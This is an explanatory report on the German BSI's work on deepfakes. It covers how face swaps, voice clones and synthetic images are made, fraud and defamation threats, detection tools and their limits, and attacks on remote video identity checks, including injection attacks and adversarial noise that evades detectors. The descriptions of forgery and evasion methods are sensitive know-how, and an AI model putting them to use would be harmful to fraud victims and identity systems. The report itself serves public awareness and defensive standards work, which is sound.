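# The BSI on deepfakes, synthetic media and AI in biometric systems

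## How the BSI describes forged video, voices and text, and the harm they can do

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, or BSI) is Germany's national cybersecurity agency, founded in 1991 and based in Bonn. Its tasks under federal law range from defending the government's own networks to advising companies and private citizens on using information technology safely. Deepfakes are images, videos, voice recordings or texts that AI has generated or altered to pass for genuine. The BSI explains them to the public, commissions research on detecting them, and writes technical requirements for the identity checks that a good deepfake might defeat.

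Markus Ullmann, who headed the BSI's unit for biometric systems and deepfakes in 2022, explained in the BSI podcast episode *Deepfakes* (2022) that his colleagues first break a system and only then define requirements and test criteria for a better one. They had started working on video and audio forgery about eighteen months earlier with no experience of it, using open-source tools and improving them where they could. Ullmann added that anyone with the time and resources could do much the same. In another episode, a BSI biometrics specialist said that searching for weaknesses practically always turns some up.

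These units are interested in faces and voices because biometric systems also use them to recognize people. Biometric verification (1:1) compares a person with one stored reference, such as the photo in an identity document, to confirm a claimed identity. Biometric identification (1:N) searches many stored references to find out who a person is. According to the BSI's *Biometrie als KI-Anwendungsfeld*, developers of both kinds of system increasingly rely on AI models to decide whether two recordings belong to the same person.

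The "deep" in deepfake refers to deep neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of examples. Ullmann kept to that meaning when the podcast's hosts asked about a 2022 case in which several European mayors, including Berlin's, held video calls with someone they took for Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Relying on a journalist's analysis, Ullmann thought it most likely that the pranksters had cut up and reassembled a genuine interview from April, probably without AI. That would make it a fake but not a deepfake, though Ullmann thought the label mattered less than the fact that the mayors' offices had been fooled. The BSI covers generated text together with forged video and audio, while the EU's AI Act defines deepfakes more narrowly, as images, sound or video. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (2026),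 a technology assessment for the German parliament, adopts the AI Act's definition.

### How the forgeries work

The BSI describes the methods in *Deep Fakes*, an undated English-language guidance page. For video, it starts with face swapping, which replaces one person's face with another's while keeping the expression, lighting and gaze. The usual tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds an image from that code. The encoder, which does the compressing, learns to capture expression and lighting, while the decoder, which does the rebuilding, learns to draw a particular face. To make the swap, the software encodes a frame showing the attacker and passes the code to the decoder trained on the target's face, which produces an image of the target with the attacker's expression. A trade-press report, Biometric Update's *BioID shares sobering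 research on deepfakes and biometric liveness detection with EAB*, describes the same exchange of encoder and decoder between two people. Artefacts, the visible or audible flaws of a forging method, tend to appear in places such as the seam between the new face and the original head.

The BSI writes that a few minutes of video of the target are enough to train a face-swapping model, but the video must be sharp and show as many expressions and angles as possible. A network trained on few profile views renders profiles badly. Commercially available graphics cards can train models good enough for close-ups in full HD, and some models swap faces in real time or with a slight delay.

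Face reenactment keeps the target's face in the video but lets a manipulator control it. The software builds a 3D model of the face from a video stream, and the manipulator controls the model with their own video stream. When the manipulator smiles or speaks, the target appears to do the same. The method is particularly suited to forging statements because it can match the target's lip movements to words they never spoke.

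Wholly synthetic faces have no target, since the people shown do not exist. The BSI does not explain how the networks produce them, but the Deutscher Bundestag report describes two designs. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces an image and a discriminator classifies it as real or forged. The generator adjusts in response to the result, and its images improve over many rounds. A diffusion model learns from pictures to which the training software adds noise, step by step, until nothing in them is recognisable. The model learns to reverse those steps, so it can start from pure noise and produce a photorealistic picture. Both designs can also be used to depict real people. With some further training, a diffusion model can produce pictures of a particular celebrity, and *Deepfakes in Criminal Investigations* (2025) lists GANs and encoder-decoder networks among the architectures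 behind today's deepfakes, including voice forgeries.

The BSI describes two ways to forge a voice. A text-to-speech system turns written text into a recording, ideally with the vocal characteristics of a chosen person. Voice conversion changes an existing recording so that another person seems to speak the same words. Either can in principle deceive a human listener or a machine. The BSI says that a high-quality forgery requires several hours of the target's speech, in recordings as consistent as possible, which is much more data than forging a face requires. A forger can reduce this to a few minutes by first training the system on a large database of other speakers, so that it only has to learn what is particular to the target's voice. The BSI describes methods that need only seconds of speech and no new training as research, and says they produce lower quality.

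A language model plausibly continues a few opening words, choosing each next word according to how probable it is after the words before it. According to the BSI, the resulting texts are long, coherent and, at first glance, indistinguishable from human writing. It mentions messages, blog entries and chat replies as possible uses.

### The demonstration with the agency's president

Ullmann's unit had trouble finding people willing to have themselves forged. In the end Arne Schönbohm, then president of the BSI, took part. For the video, the team filmed Schönbohm and the person playing the attacker for about five to ten minutes, trained a face-swapping model on both, and put Schönbohm's face on the attacker in real time. The same film contains two voice forgeries. A text-to-speech system generated passages in Schönbohm's voice, and a voice-conversion system made the off-screen narrator sound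 like him. The training used about ten minutes of audio.

The sources differ on where that audio came from. According to the guidance, the team extracted it from public videos of only medium quality, which anyone could have done without Schönbohm's knowledge. Ullmann recalled in the podcast that the team had been able to record Schönbohm's voice. The team may have done both, for different versions. The face swap used footage made for the purpose, so it shows what a forger can do with good material more than what a forger can do to a stranger. This distinction hardly matters for a politician or an executive with hours of interviews online.

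The BSI claims only that the fake is "relatively high-quality", and it did not measure how many viewers the film would fool. In the accompanying sound samples, Schönbohm's forged voice says that listeners can still recognise the forgery but will find this very difficult once the technology matures.

### Five threats, and why remote checks are the most exposed

The agency names five ways criminals or political actors could use these methods. Two exploit a victim's trust in a familiar person. In targeted phishing, the forger poses as someone the victim knows to obtain information or access. In fraud, the forger seeks money, and the BSI's example is a phone call in the chief executive's voice instructing an employee to make a transfer. *Deepfakes*, by the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, cites a British energy company whose head transferred a six-figure sum on the orders of a caller using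 a cloned voice, apparently that of the chairperson of the German parent company. In the 2022 episode, the BSI knew of only two cases of fraud with a cloned voice, one at an English company and one involving a bank director in Hong Kong, both from press reports that it could not vouch for.

Forged statements by a prominent person can make a disinformation campaign more credible, and forged scenes can defame anyone and do lasting damage to their reputation. The mere suspicion of a forgery can also have an effect. One of the podcast's hosts recalled that in Gabon, opponents of an ailing president, including the military, took his stiff video address as a sign that he was long dead, and unrest followed.

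Under defamation, the guidance refers only to portraying a person "in any situation". It does not name sexualised deepfakes, which insert real people into pornographic scenes without their consent. The BSI later devoted a podcast episode to them, *Deepfakes & bildbasierte sexualisierte Gewalt* (2026). Its guest, the jurist Jacqueline Sittig, cited three studies in which pornography made up 93, 96 and 98 percent of all deepfakes, with women as the subjects of about 99 percent of the pornographic ones. Three studies are weak support for such exact percentages, and the Bundestag's assessors doubt how robust the few existing counts are. But if the figures are even roughly right, the earlier guidance does not name the most common use of the technology in its list of threats.

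The remaining threat, defeating biometric systems, is the one closest to the BSI's technical work. The agency considers remote procedures especially promising for attackers because the operator receives only the output signal. A bank that recognises customers by voice over the telephone, or a service that identifies them by video, does not control the recording device or what happens to the recording afterwards. At a border gate, by contrast, the authority owns the camera, so a forger would have to deceive it physically or tamper with the equipment. This argument does not depend on the quality of any particular forging method, so it has remained valid as the methods have improved.

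In a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system, researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC confirmed that a forged voice can get past a telephone login. They tested the voice login of a major German insurance company, using a voice forged from a ten-minute recording of a speech the target had given in public. It gave them access to the target's personal account. The institute does not name the insurer or give the number of attempts, so the result proves that such a login can fail but not how often it would. The test avoids a possible objection to the Schönbohm film, because the researchers worked from a public speech and had to deceive a real product.

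### Which parts of the guidance have aged

The guidance still describes the EU's AI rules as a European Commission draft, though they became law in June 2024. The passage on text is the most clearly out of date. The BSI wrote that training and running powerful language models took more computing power than consumers had, so private individuals depended on cloud services. It also wrote that chatbots simulating a conversation partner were likely to follow, and these have long been available. The hosts of the BSI podcast used an AI to write security tips for their listeners from transcripts of earlier episodes.

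Forging a voice now takes much less material than the figure of several hours suggests. The German research network DFN (2025) warns that a few seconds are enough for a deepfake call that sounds like one's own child or a colleague. Baden-Württemberg's cybersecurity agency, CSBW, likewise writes in *Wie Cyberkriminelle unsere Sinne herausfordern* (2026) that short clips are enough, and that criminals search social networks for them to use in the "grandchild trick", in which a caller poses as a relative in need of money. Both sources are awareness leaflets, and neither reports a measurement. A voice made from a few seconds of material may well fail to get past a voice login but still convince a frightened grandparent on a poor line, which is enough for fraud.

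Fake video has also become easier to make. The BSI described synthetic people as limited to single images, whereas the Deutscher Bundestag report lists several commercial generators that make video from a written description or a picture. In the agency's podcast of May 2026, the host Hardy Röde mentioned tools that can show a person dancing from one uploaded photo, and Sittig said a high-quality sexualised deepfake requires a few pictures from the internet. These tools generate a new scene rather than swap a face into existing footage, so the BSI's estimate of a few minutes of video may still be fair for a careful face swap. The difference matters little to the person at risk, because someone who has never appeared on video can now be shown in a fake one.

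The guidance also assumed that the forger would be a "technically savvy" layperson. According to the Bundestag's assessors, the tools are now so easy to use that people with little technical knowledge can produce deepfakes, and forgers can alter picture and sound in a live video conference. The BSI had foreseen most of this. It expected forgers to need less and less data and expertise, and attacks to become more frequent as a result.

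### How many people meet such fraud

It is hard to establish whether attacks have become more frequent. The parliamentary report, last updated in August 2025, found no exact data on how widely people use deepfake technology.

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, published a more recent figure in a press release of 26 October. *Cyberkriminelle täuschen häufiger mit Deepfakes* (2026) reports that one person in eleven has fallen victim online to AI-generated videos, photos or voice messages. Cybercrime of all kinds affected 64 percent of internet users within twelve months. The figure of one in eleven, about 9 percent, leaves out people who never realised that AI had deceived them, and it may include some ordinary tricks that the victims put down to AI. Undetected cases are probably not rare, because almost half of the internet users in the Cybersecurity Monitor 2026 say they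 can identify AI-generated content but very few look closely, according to heise online's *AI fraud*. Police records are unlikely to fill the gap, because by Bitkom's count just under a fifth of those affected by cybercrime go to the police.

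## Judging whether an image, recording or call is genuine

People who doubt a video or voice message can start by looking and listening for artefacts. The BSI writes that knowing the typical artefacts makes it significantly easier to spot a fake, and explains where most of them come from.

### Flaws in faces and voices

Skin colour or texture may change at the seam of a face swap, and part of the original face, such as a second set of eyebrows, is visible in some frames. Teeth and eyes can look blurred because face-swapping models often fail to draw sharp contours. Gaps in the training footage can also limit facial expressions, make the lighting inconsistent, or leave the model with a poorly learned profile view, which blurs when the head turns quickly.

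Forged voices often sound metallic. A text-to-speech system trained on German may mispronounce an English word, and one trained on poor recordings tends to speak in a monotone. Most methods copy the timbre of a voice better than the person's way of speaking, so the accent or the stress on a word may be wrong even when the voice sounds right. Unusual input, such as a very long text or a recording that includes silence, can produce unnatural noises. High-quality forgeries tend to lag in conversation, because the system needs part of a sentence before it can convert the speech well. The BSI recommends a Fraunhofer AISEC application that lets people practice recognizing forged audio.

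Many of these flaws come from too little training data or from a model that cannot draw fine detail, so they diminish as the data and models improve. A model that has already learned from many other faces needs fewer profile views of the target, and one trained on several languages can cope with an English name in a German sentence. A tool that generates the whole picture leaves no seam around the face, because it doesn't have to blend the face into another head. According to Fraunhofer SIT's *Deepfake-Detektor enttarnt Betrüger in Echtzeit* (2026), people often can no longer spot a well-made deepfake by eye. *Multimodale Deepfake-Erkennung in der Praxis* (Jarvers, Bezzaoui and Fegert, 2026) reports that even trained people can hardly tell the best deepfakes from authentic media.

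Live calls are still a good place to look for signs of forgery, since the forger cannot correct the material by hand before the victim sees it. However, a weak connection also blurs faces, delays replies and makes voices metallic, so these signs can make a genuine caller seem suspicious. An error such as a second set of eyebrows is strong evidence of a forgery, though the absence of visible errors is only weak evidence that the person is real.

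### Confirming the source through another channel

The BSI also advises people to consider the source when judging what they see or hear. For example, a clerk in an accounts department might receive a video call, apparently from the chief executive, asking them to send 200,000 euros to a new supplier within the hour and tell nobody. Without having to decide whether the face is real, the clerk can end the call without paying and call the chief executive on the number in the company directory. A number shown on the display or offered by the caller is unreliable because an attacker may control it.

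The clerk then dials the number from the directory and asks whether the chief executive ordered the payment, naming the amount and the account. If nobody answers, the clerk holds the payment until someone else with the authority to approve it independently confirms the order. Other participants in the original call cannot confirm it, since the attacker may have faked them too.

This check works however good the forgery is. The attacker would have to control the chief executive's phone as well as imitate their face, which is possible but much harder. In practice, the check is more likely to fail because the clerk feels unable to make a superior wait. A company can prevent this by setting the rule in advance and having its executives promise not to blame anyone for a delayed payment.

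The sums involved justify spending a few minutes on checks. All About Industries' *Early Warning System AI Detects Deepfakes in Video Conferences* describes a victim who transferred nearly 500,000 US dollars, though the money was recoverable. The same article reports more than 1,200 cases of video fraud in Singapore in January 2026, compared with 43 in January 2025. Changes in reporting may explain part of this steep increase.

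The BSI and the police crime prevention office commissioned the Cybersecurity Monitor 2026, a representative survey of more than 3,000 people in Germany. heise online reports that 47 percent of respondents think they can recognise AI fakes, but only 28 percent have looked for visual flaws such as faulty shadows or deformed limbs, and only 19 percent have checked whether the source is reliable. A third have never used any of the common methods. These answers measure confidence and habits rather than skill, so they do not establish the claim in heise online's headline that Germans overestimate their ability.

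In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas tested how well people spot AI-generated images by having 104 participants classify 50 images. Participants tended to be overconfident, and they found images from newer generators harder to spot. The images showed landscapes, architecture and interiors, so the results may not apply to faces, which people know much better.

### What signatures and labels can prove

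Another approach is to secure genuine material from the start. A camera can compute a short fingerprint of each photo or video and sign it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the camera's key signed it. The BSI values both properties but points out that a signature cannot stop the source from manipulating the material before signing it. Signing during recording reduces this risk, and the BSI describes it as a current development.

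A valid signature covers the file, not the scene in front of the camera. If someone photographs a screen showing a deepfake, the photo can still carry a valid signature. A signature also doesn't show that a caption is true or that nobody staged the event. A missing signature doesn't show that a photo is fake, because many genuine photos have none. According to the Deutscher Bundestag report, malicious actors can also manipulate or bypass both signatures and digital watermarks, which are marks embedded in the content itself.

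Labels identify artificial content rather than genuine content. A duty to label all AI-made content was among the most popular demands in the Cybersecurity Monitor, and the EU's AI Act already imposes part of this duty. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI generators have had to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has had to disclose that it is artificial. The July 2026 amendment gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks but did not change the disclosure duty, so both duties now apply. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough. Private individuals acting for personal purposes are exempt from the disclosure duty, and fraudsters will ignore it.

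Correct labels can also mislead people. *AI labels in practice*, a summary of a 2026 user study from the Bochum research cluster CASA, reports that participants often judged true information to be false when it came with a labelled AI image. They also put more trust in claims illustrated with real photos taken out of context. Participants seem to have treated the label, which only gives the image's origin, as a judgment of whether the message was true.

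### What detection software achieves

The BSI distinguishes media forensics from automated detectors. In media forensics, experts look for traces of manipulation and can explain what they find. Automated detectors are usually neural networks trained on large collections of real and forged material, and the BSI gives two warnings about them.

A detector works fairly reliably on material similar to its training data, but its accuracy can drop when, for instance, a forger uses a method that was absent from that data. As evidence, the BSI cites the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020, in which the best model reached an average accuracy of 65.18 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That figure is too old to show how well current detectors perform.

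Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) report much better results for still images in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*. They assembled 108,750 real images and 185,750 synthetic ones from 42 generators, and matched the two groups in resolution and compression so that detectors could not just learn to tell file types apart. They then distorted half of the test images with up to five successive changes, such as blurring, noise or compression. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen synthetic image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

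The winning team scored 0.9974 on untouched images and 0.9723 on distorted ones. Other teams' scores fell far more. The ninth-placed team scored 0.9953 on untouched images but only 0.8336 on distorted ones. This matters because people usually see images after a platform or messaging app has compressed them. Hopf and Timofte (2026), who organised a companion challenge on deepfakes, observe that researchers have studied robustness to poor image quality less than generalisation.

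The results are weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. The organisers kept most of the best generators out of the training set they supplied, but they let teams add their own data. The winners trained on millions of images, including some from current commercial generators of the kind reserved for the test. Their score shows how well a well-resourced team can do when it trains on images from current generators, but it is much weaker evidence of how a detector performs on methods absent from its training data. The contest also covered images generated from text, not face swaps in video, so its scores are not comparable with the 65.18 percent.

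Detectors for audio and live video are less advanced. *Text vs Speech* (2026) found that audio detectors perform poorly on real deepfakes from Instagram. Analysing what the speaker says as well as how the recording sounds raised the F1 score to 74.3 percent. This score combines the share of fakes found with the share of alarms that are correct. In October 2026, Fraunhofer SIT presented a detector for video conferences that scores how likely each face on the screen is to be a deepfake. Its accuracy depends on the lighting and transmission quality, and the institute's announcement gives no accuracy figure. A clerk who receives a suspicious call should still ring back.

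The BSI's second warning is about adversarial noise, meaning tiny, deliberate changes to an image. Changes too small for people to see can still stop a detector from classifying the image as fake. The BSI considers it impossible to rule out such attacks completely, and wants developers to make them harder to carry out. The Deutscher Bundestag report points out that forgers can also use detectors to make their deepfakes harder to detect.

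### RealOrRender

The BSI has funded an attempt to build a more robust detector. *RealOrRender*, from Fraunhofer IOSB, an image analysis institute in Karlsruhe, describes the institute's project for still images, which ran from September 2024 to May 2026. The system has an AI image generator rebuild an image, then measures how much the copy differs from the original (the reconstruction error). A generator can usually rebuild a synthetic image more accurately than a photograph, because the synthetic image resembles what such a generator produces. A large error therefore suggests that the image is a real photo.

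The reconstruction error is not reliable on its own. *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) gives examples in which fakes produced larger errors than real photos, the opposite of what the test assumes. The rebuilding model in these examples was an early version of Stable Diffusion, and the fakes came from quite different generators. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) adds that the simple error works best when real and synthetic images differ clearly, which is less and less the case. RealOrRender therefore combines the error with a conventional classifier trained on examples and gives the user a percentage.

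RealOrRender also shows which parts of the image contributed to the verdict. Such methods score each pixel by its importance to the detector's prediction, as *AI-Generated Images* (2026) explains. RealOrRender displays these scores either as a coloured heatmap or by whole segments of the image, such as a face. The BSI is to receive a demonstrator in which a user uploads an image and gets the verdict, the explanation and a short written summary.

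Fraunhofer IOSB's summer 2026 announcement, *Reliably Detecting and Clearly Explaining Deepfake Images*, gives an overall detection rate of 85 to 91 percent. If this is the share of fakes that the system catches, it misses 9 to 15 in every hundred. The announcement does not give the share of real photos that the system wrongly flags, which matters just as much to a press agency or a court. It shows a picture that the system rated a deepfake with 100 percent probability, but given the overall detection rate, users should not take such a score as certainty.

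The institute says that two project reports document the work. The BSI published the first, *Detection of Images Generated by Multi-Modal Models*, on 3 June 2025. In it, Burkart and colleagues (2025) tested the hybrid on a new and diverse dataset of their own, where it outperformed existing state-of-the-art detectors. That supports combining the two methods, although developers who also build the test set have an advantage, even if they do not intend it.

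The team also compared the explanation methods by numerical criteria. Some did well, including a hybrid the team developed, but others could not adequately explain complex detectors. In user studies of how far people trusted the explanations, participants found them helpful and persuasive. However, an explanation can be persuasive even when the detector's verdict is wrong. A heatmap shows investigators where the detector found its evidence, but they still have to judge whether that evidence is good.

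Newer research raises doubts about whether such systems would withstand a determined forger. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied three detectors that rely on the reconstruction error alone. Small changes to synthetic images increased this error, so the fakes passed for real photos. With strong enough changes, all three detectors did no better than chance. The effect largely persisted after compression and blurring. The experiments used only 300 synthetic and 100 real images, but a larger sample would probably show the same weakness, because it lies in the principle the detectors share.

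These findings apply only partly to RealOrRender. It bases half of its assessment on the same principle, but Demchenko and colleagues deliberately left out detectors with a trained classifier and warn that their attacks may not work on them. Such detectors can still be misled. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2026) misled four of them without knowing how they worked, and found similar weaknesses in a commercial service. Because RealOrRender combines both approaches, a forger would probably have to mislead both parts at once. Demchenko and colleagues leave attacks on both types together to future research, so RealOrRender's resistance is plausible but unproven.

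### How much an alarm is worth

Even when nobody attacks a detector, most of its alarms can be false. In an invented example, a platform checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are synthetic. Its detector is right 90 percent of the time on both real and synthetic images. It flags 90 of the synthetic images but also 990 of the 9,900 real ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or 8.3 percent, are correct.

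This happens because so few of the images are fake. If half of the 10,000 images were synthetic, the same detector would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so nine in ten alarms would be correct. A detector like RealOrRender is therefore more useful to an investigator who already has grounds to suspect a particular image than to a platform that screens every upload.

A platform could send the 1,080 flagged images through a second detector that is just as accurate. If the two detectors made errors independently, 81 synthetic images and 99 real photos would still be flagged, so 45 percent of the flags would be correct. But two detectors trained on similar data are likely to misclassify the same photos, so the gain would be smaller. The platform could also ask the photographer for the original file, which would add a different kind of evidence.

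## Checking a person's identity over video

Remote identity proofing means establishing who someone is over the internet, usually from their face and an identity document. A bank may need it to open an account for a stranger, because it has no trusted number to ring, unlike a clerk who doubts a call from the chief executive and can check the company directory. The BSI has written two papers on the subject with ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency: *Remote Identity Proofing* (December 2023) and its follow-up, *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding* (July 2025).

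Both papers concentrate on enrolment, when someone first receives an electronic identity. An impostor who passes enrolment gets a credential that other services may accept without checking their identity again.

### Presentation and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a silicone mask or a screen playing a manipulated video. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false data into the system behind it. For example, software that imitates a camera can send a deepfake to the identification service as if it were footage from a phone's camera.

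A test against presentation attacks checks for signs of an object in front of the lens, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the surface of a mask. An injected video has no such signs because nothing false was in front of a lens, so the service must check whether the data really came from the camera. A product can therefore reject every mask in a laboratory and still accept an injected face swap, which is why the two kinds of attack have separate test standards. In 2023 the agencies classified filming a manipulated image on a screen as injection, but in 2025 they listed it as a presentation attack. The newer classification fits the tests better because the false image still passes through the camera.

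Attackers can also choose poor lighting or a low frame rate to hide flaws. They can repeat an attack many times at little risk, whereas someone who hands a forged card to an official has to appear in person.

### From the document to the decision

A remote check begins with the identity document. The applicant photographs it, films it or scans its chip with a phone. An attacker can hold up a forged or altered card, replay a recording of one on a screen, or create one with computer graphics and inject the result.

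The operator then has to decide whether the document is genuine. Identity documents were designed for an official to hold, so many of their security features cannot be checked on video. An ordinary video cannot show raised structures or the response to infrared light, and a still photo cannot properly show a hologram, which changes with the viewing angle. Most services also use text recognition software to read the name and date of birth from the picture. Poor light or focus causes errors in this step, and an attacker can exploit the step to get false data into the record.

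ANSSI and BSI consider reading the chip the most secure way to get a document's data. In passive authentication, software checks the signed data on the chip for changes. This doesn't prove that the applicant has the document, because an attacker could copy the data from a passport once and submit them repeatedly. For proof of possession, the agencies require active authentication or chip authentication, in which the chip itself has to respond, but some passports support neither. In 2023, German law allowed only government services to read the personal and biometric data from the chip, so private providers had to use a weaker method. Even government services could read the data only after an officer had compared the holder with the printed photo.

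Next, the applicant films their face. The agencies want a smooth video that is long and sharp enough for both software and people to examine. They set the minimum resolution at 720p, explicitly as a value for late 2023. This is meant to stop attackers from using blur to hide a mask or a face swap.

Software then compares the face with the photo from the document. Twins, look-alikes and images that an attacker has altered to mislead the algorithm can defeat this comparison. An insider with access to the training data could build in a backdoor. Accuracy can also differ between ethnic groups if the training data are unbalanced. Developers keep retraining these models, and a test result may not hold for the next version, so the agencies call for extensive audits and vulnerability tests after every update.

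A mask or a deepfake can produce a matching face, so the service must also test that the person is live and that the video has not been tampered with. The agencies ask services to detect both types of attack, check for glitches and inconsistent motion, and use random challenges. In a random challenge, the service asks the applicant to do something unpredictable, such as turning their head in a certain direction. A prerecorded video is unlikely to contain the right movement, and a live forgery may show artefacts when the attacker performs it. Random challenges should still protect against recordings after live forgeries stop showing these artefacts.

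Trained operators should also review the material. The agencies expect them to notice things that separate automated tests miss, such as odd behaviour by the applicant, but give no figures for how many more attacks operators catch. Since even trained people struggle with the best deepfakes, operators probably cannot make up for a weak technical check.

For the final decision, the BSI's guideline on identity checks requires every test that compares the person with the document to succeed, so a good face match cannot make up for a wrong PIN. The provider must also protect its own servers, because an attacker who breaks into them would not need to deceive anyone.

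### How TR-03147 grades an identity check

BSI's guideline *TR-03147 Assurance Level Assessment of Procedures for Identity Verification of Natural Persons*, currently in version 1.0.6, makes very different procedures comparable by grading them as normal, substantial or high. These grades meet the minimum requirements for identity checks at the EU's three levels of assurance (low, substantial and high), which express how far an electronic identity can be trusted. The details below come from version 1.0.5, BSI's *Technische Richtlinie TR-03147 Vertrauensniveaubewertung von Verfahren zur Identitätsprüfung natürlicher Personen* (2018).

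The grade depends on how much effort an attacker needs. Evaluators estimate the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack takes and convert them into points, which add up to the attack potential. A procedure must withstand attacks with a potential up to "enhanced-basic" for the grade "normal", up to "moderate" for "substantial", and up to "high" for "high". One reproducible attack within the relevant range rules the procedure out for that grade. If an attack works only some of the time, evaluators compare its success rate with a maximum they set beforehand.

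A single weak point can ruin an identity check, so the whole check gets the lowest grade among its necessary parts. Suppose a bank asks customers to film their German identity card and their face in a live call with an employee. The BSI presumes that the card's resistance to forgery is "high", and the evaluators might grade the comparison of face and photo as "substantial". They must also consider whether an attacker could manipulate the picture of the card on its way to the bank. *Praktischer Angriff auf Video-Ident* (Tschirsich, 2022) reports that the BSI found in 2018 that video identification did not withstand even a moderate attack potential. If that applies to this bank, its check can reach "normal" at best.

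The bank could not improve the grade by keeping secret which holograms its employees inspect, because the BSI assumes that attackers know. Filming the card and the face together creates a further weakness, because the same kind of software can alter both in a video stream. In a branch, an impostor would need a forged card and a disguise, which take different skills. Reading the chip would help with the card, since evaluators count the better of the physical and the digital authenticity check. The bank would still check the face over video, so resistance to deepfakes might then limit the grade.

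### The Chaos Computer Club's demonstration of 2022

In 2017, a university institute working for the BSI showed that standard components were enough to forge the image of an identity document in a video call. The federal government said in 2019 that video identification could stay in use until it learned of actual fraud by video manipulation. In 2021, the industry associations Bitkom and VATM argued that such manipulation made no economic sense for attackers. Martin Tschirsich of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, carried out such an attack in August 2022.

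Tschirsich combined the video images of several documents into one that belonged to nobody present. With the false identity, he gained access to electronic patient records and created qualified electronic signatures, the most trusted kind of digital signature in EU law. Nobody noticed the attacks. By Tschirsich's account, they took little preparation or money, and a layperson could carry them out, whether or not a human operator was involved. According to heise online's *BSI and ANSSI warn against VideoIdent for the EU digital wallet*, six providers were affected.

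Under TR-03147, software that a layperson can operate and equipment from ordinary shops both count as low effort. If evaluators accepted Tschirsich's account and rated the attack no higher than "enhanced-basic", the procedures would not have reached even the grade "normal". The demonstration also weakened the government's argument that there were no known cases, since the victims of these attacks had not detected them.

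The authorities drew different conclusions. The federal data protection commissioner had already declared video identification unlawful where a very high level of trust is necessary, as in health care. Within days of the demonstration, gematik, the agency responsible for Germany's digital health network, told health insurers to stop using it. The financial regulator BaFin, which had described video identification as a bridging technology that year, continued to let banks use it. At the end of 2023, according to heise online, German authorities approved a further evaluation phase for its use in issuing signature certificates. Some providers had said before the demonstration that they had countermeasures against the earlier attack, and the industry opposed stricter rules that the finance ministry drafted in 2024.

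### The providers' case and the agencies' answer

Providers stress how many people they can reach. On its *VideoID* product page, B.I.A. IDENT promises a check on any internet-enabled device with a camera, with staff to help customers less used to digital services. Besides the device, customers need only a valid identity document. IDnow, a large German provider, argues that trust comes from combining identity and fraud signals, not from any single check.

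Their objections to the draft are in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's public register of lobbying. In a 2024 entry, *Verordnung zur geldwäscherechtlichen Identifizierung durch Videoidentifizierung (GwVideoIdentV)*, IDnow welcomes the aim but warns that the draft would exclude a significant number of EU identity documents and so weaken German banks. Another industry entry, from 2026, claims that video has not led to more fraud than other methods and that the draft could amount to a ban unprecedented in the EU. A third entry opposes any rule that would let companies offer video only alongside the electronic identity card.

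ANSSI and the BSI wrote in 2023 that remote identity proofing may be faster and easier than a meeting in person, and in 2025 they called video user-friendly. But they argue that the same qualities help attackers, who can repeat a successful method on a large scale without anyone seeing it. The industry's comparison of fraud rates is inconclusive because it can include only the fraud that someone discovered.

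The agencies and IDnow disagree less about combined checks than their dispute suggests, since both want several safeguards and human review. However, a record from the chip adds more to a video of a face than a second analysis of the same video does. IDnow's argument therefore holds for some combinations, but it does not show that checking by video alone is safe.

### What German rules allow

Banks may still identify new customers by video under BaFin's Circular 3/2017. Shufti Pro, a company that sells identity checks, describes the procedure as a live call in which a trained employee inspects the document, sets a liveness challenge and compares the face with the photo. A fully automated check does not meet this description. If the bank meets every requirement, the video call counts as equivalent to identification in person.

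The stricter ordinance has not replaced the circular. In June 2026, the provider WebID still listed the ordinance as a ministry draft from March 2024, in the Lobbyregister's *Austausch zu kommenden Anforderungen deutscher und europäischer Geldwäsche Regulierungen* (2026). EU law may supersede it. The new EU anti-money-laundering rules apply from 10 July 2027, according to the German Federal Bar (BRAK) overview *Geldwäscheprävention in der anwaltlichen Praxis und Geldwäscheaufsicht ab dem 10.07.2027* (2025). Shufti Pro expects that BaFin will then mainly enforce EU requirements for identity checks rather than set its own.

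### Enrolling people in the EU wallet

The EU has stricter requirements for its Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app in which people will keep official identity data and documents such as driving licences. Enrolment must meet the assurance level "high". In their July 2025 paper, ANSSI and BSI write that member states must always consider national electronic identity systems for enrolment, especially those the EU has officially recognised at that level. Germany has such a system, the online function of its identity card. According to TR-03147, these systems do better than video because cryptography protects the identity data themselves, so the check can be as secure as one in person.

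The agencies accept video-based proofing as another route if independent bodies have evaluated and certified it. The provider must establish that the face is live and untampered, that the document is genuine and in the applicant's possession, and that the two match. In 2025, though, evaluators lacked much of what they needed to test this:

- The general European standard for identity proofing, ETSI TS 119 461, was too abstract, and nobody had clearly mapped its requirements to the level high.
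- The specification for injection attacks, CEN TS 18099, lacked technical detail, while presentation attacks already had an international standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3.
- No standard existed for testing how well a service checks identity documents.
- Test specifications were neither widely available nor uniform across Europe.

The same product could therefore pass in one country and fail in another. The agencies called for uniform tests tied to the level "high", compulsory testing against both kinds of attack as soon as possible, and test criteria for documents. They also wanted countries to give assessment bodies the legal power to carry out sufficient tests.

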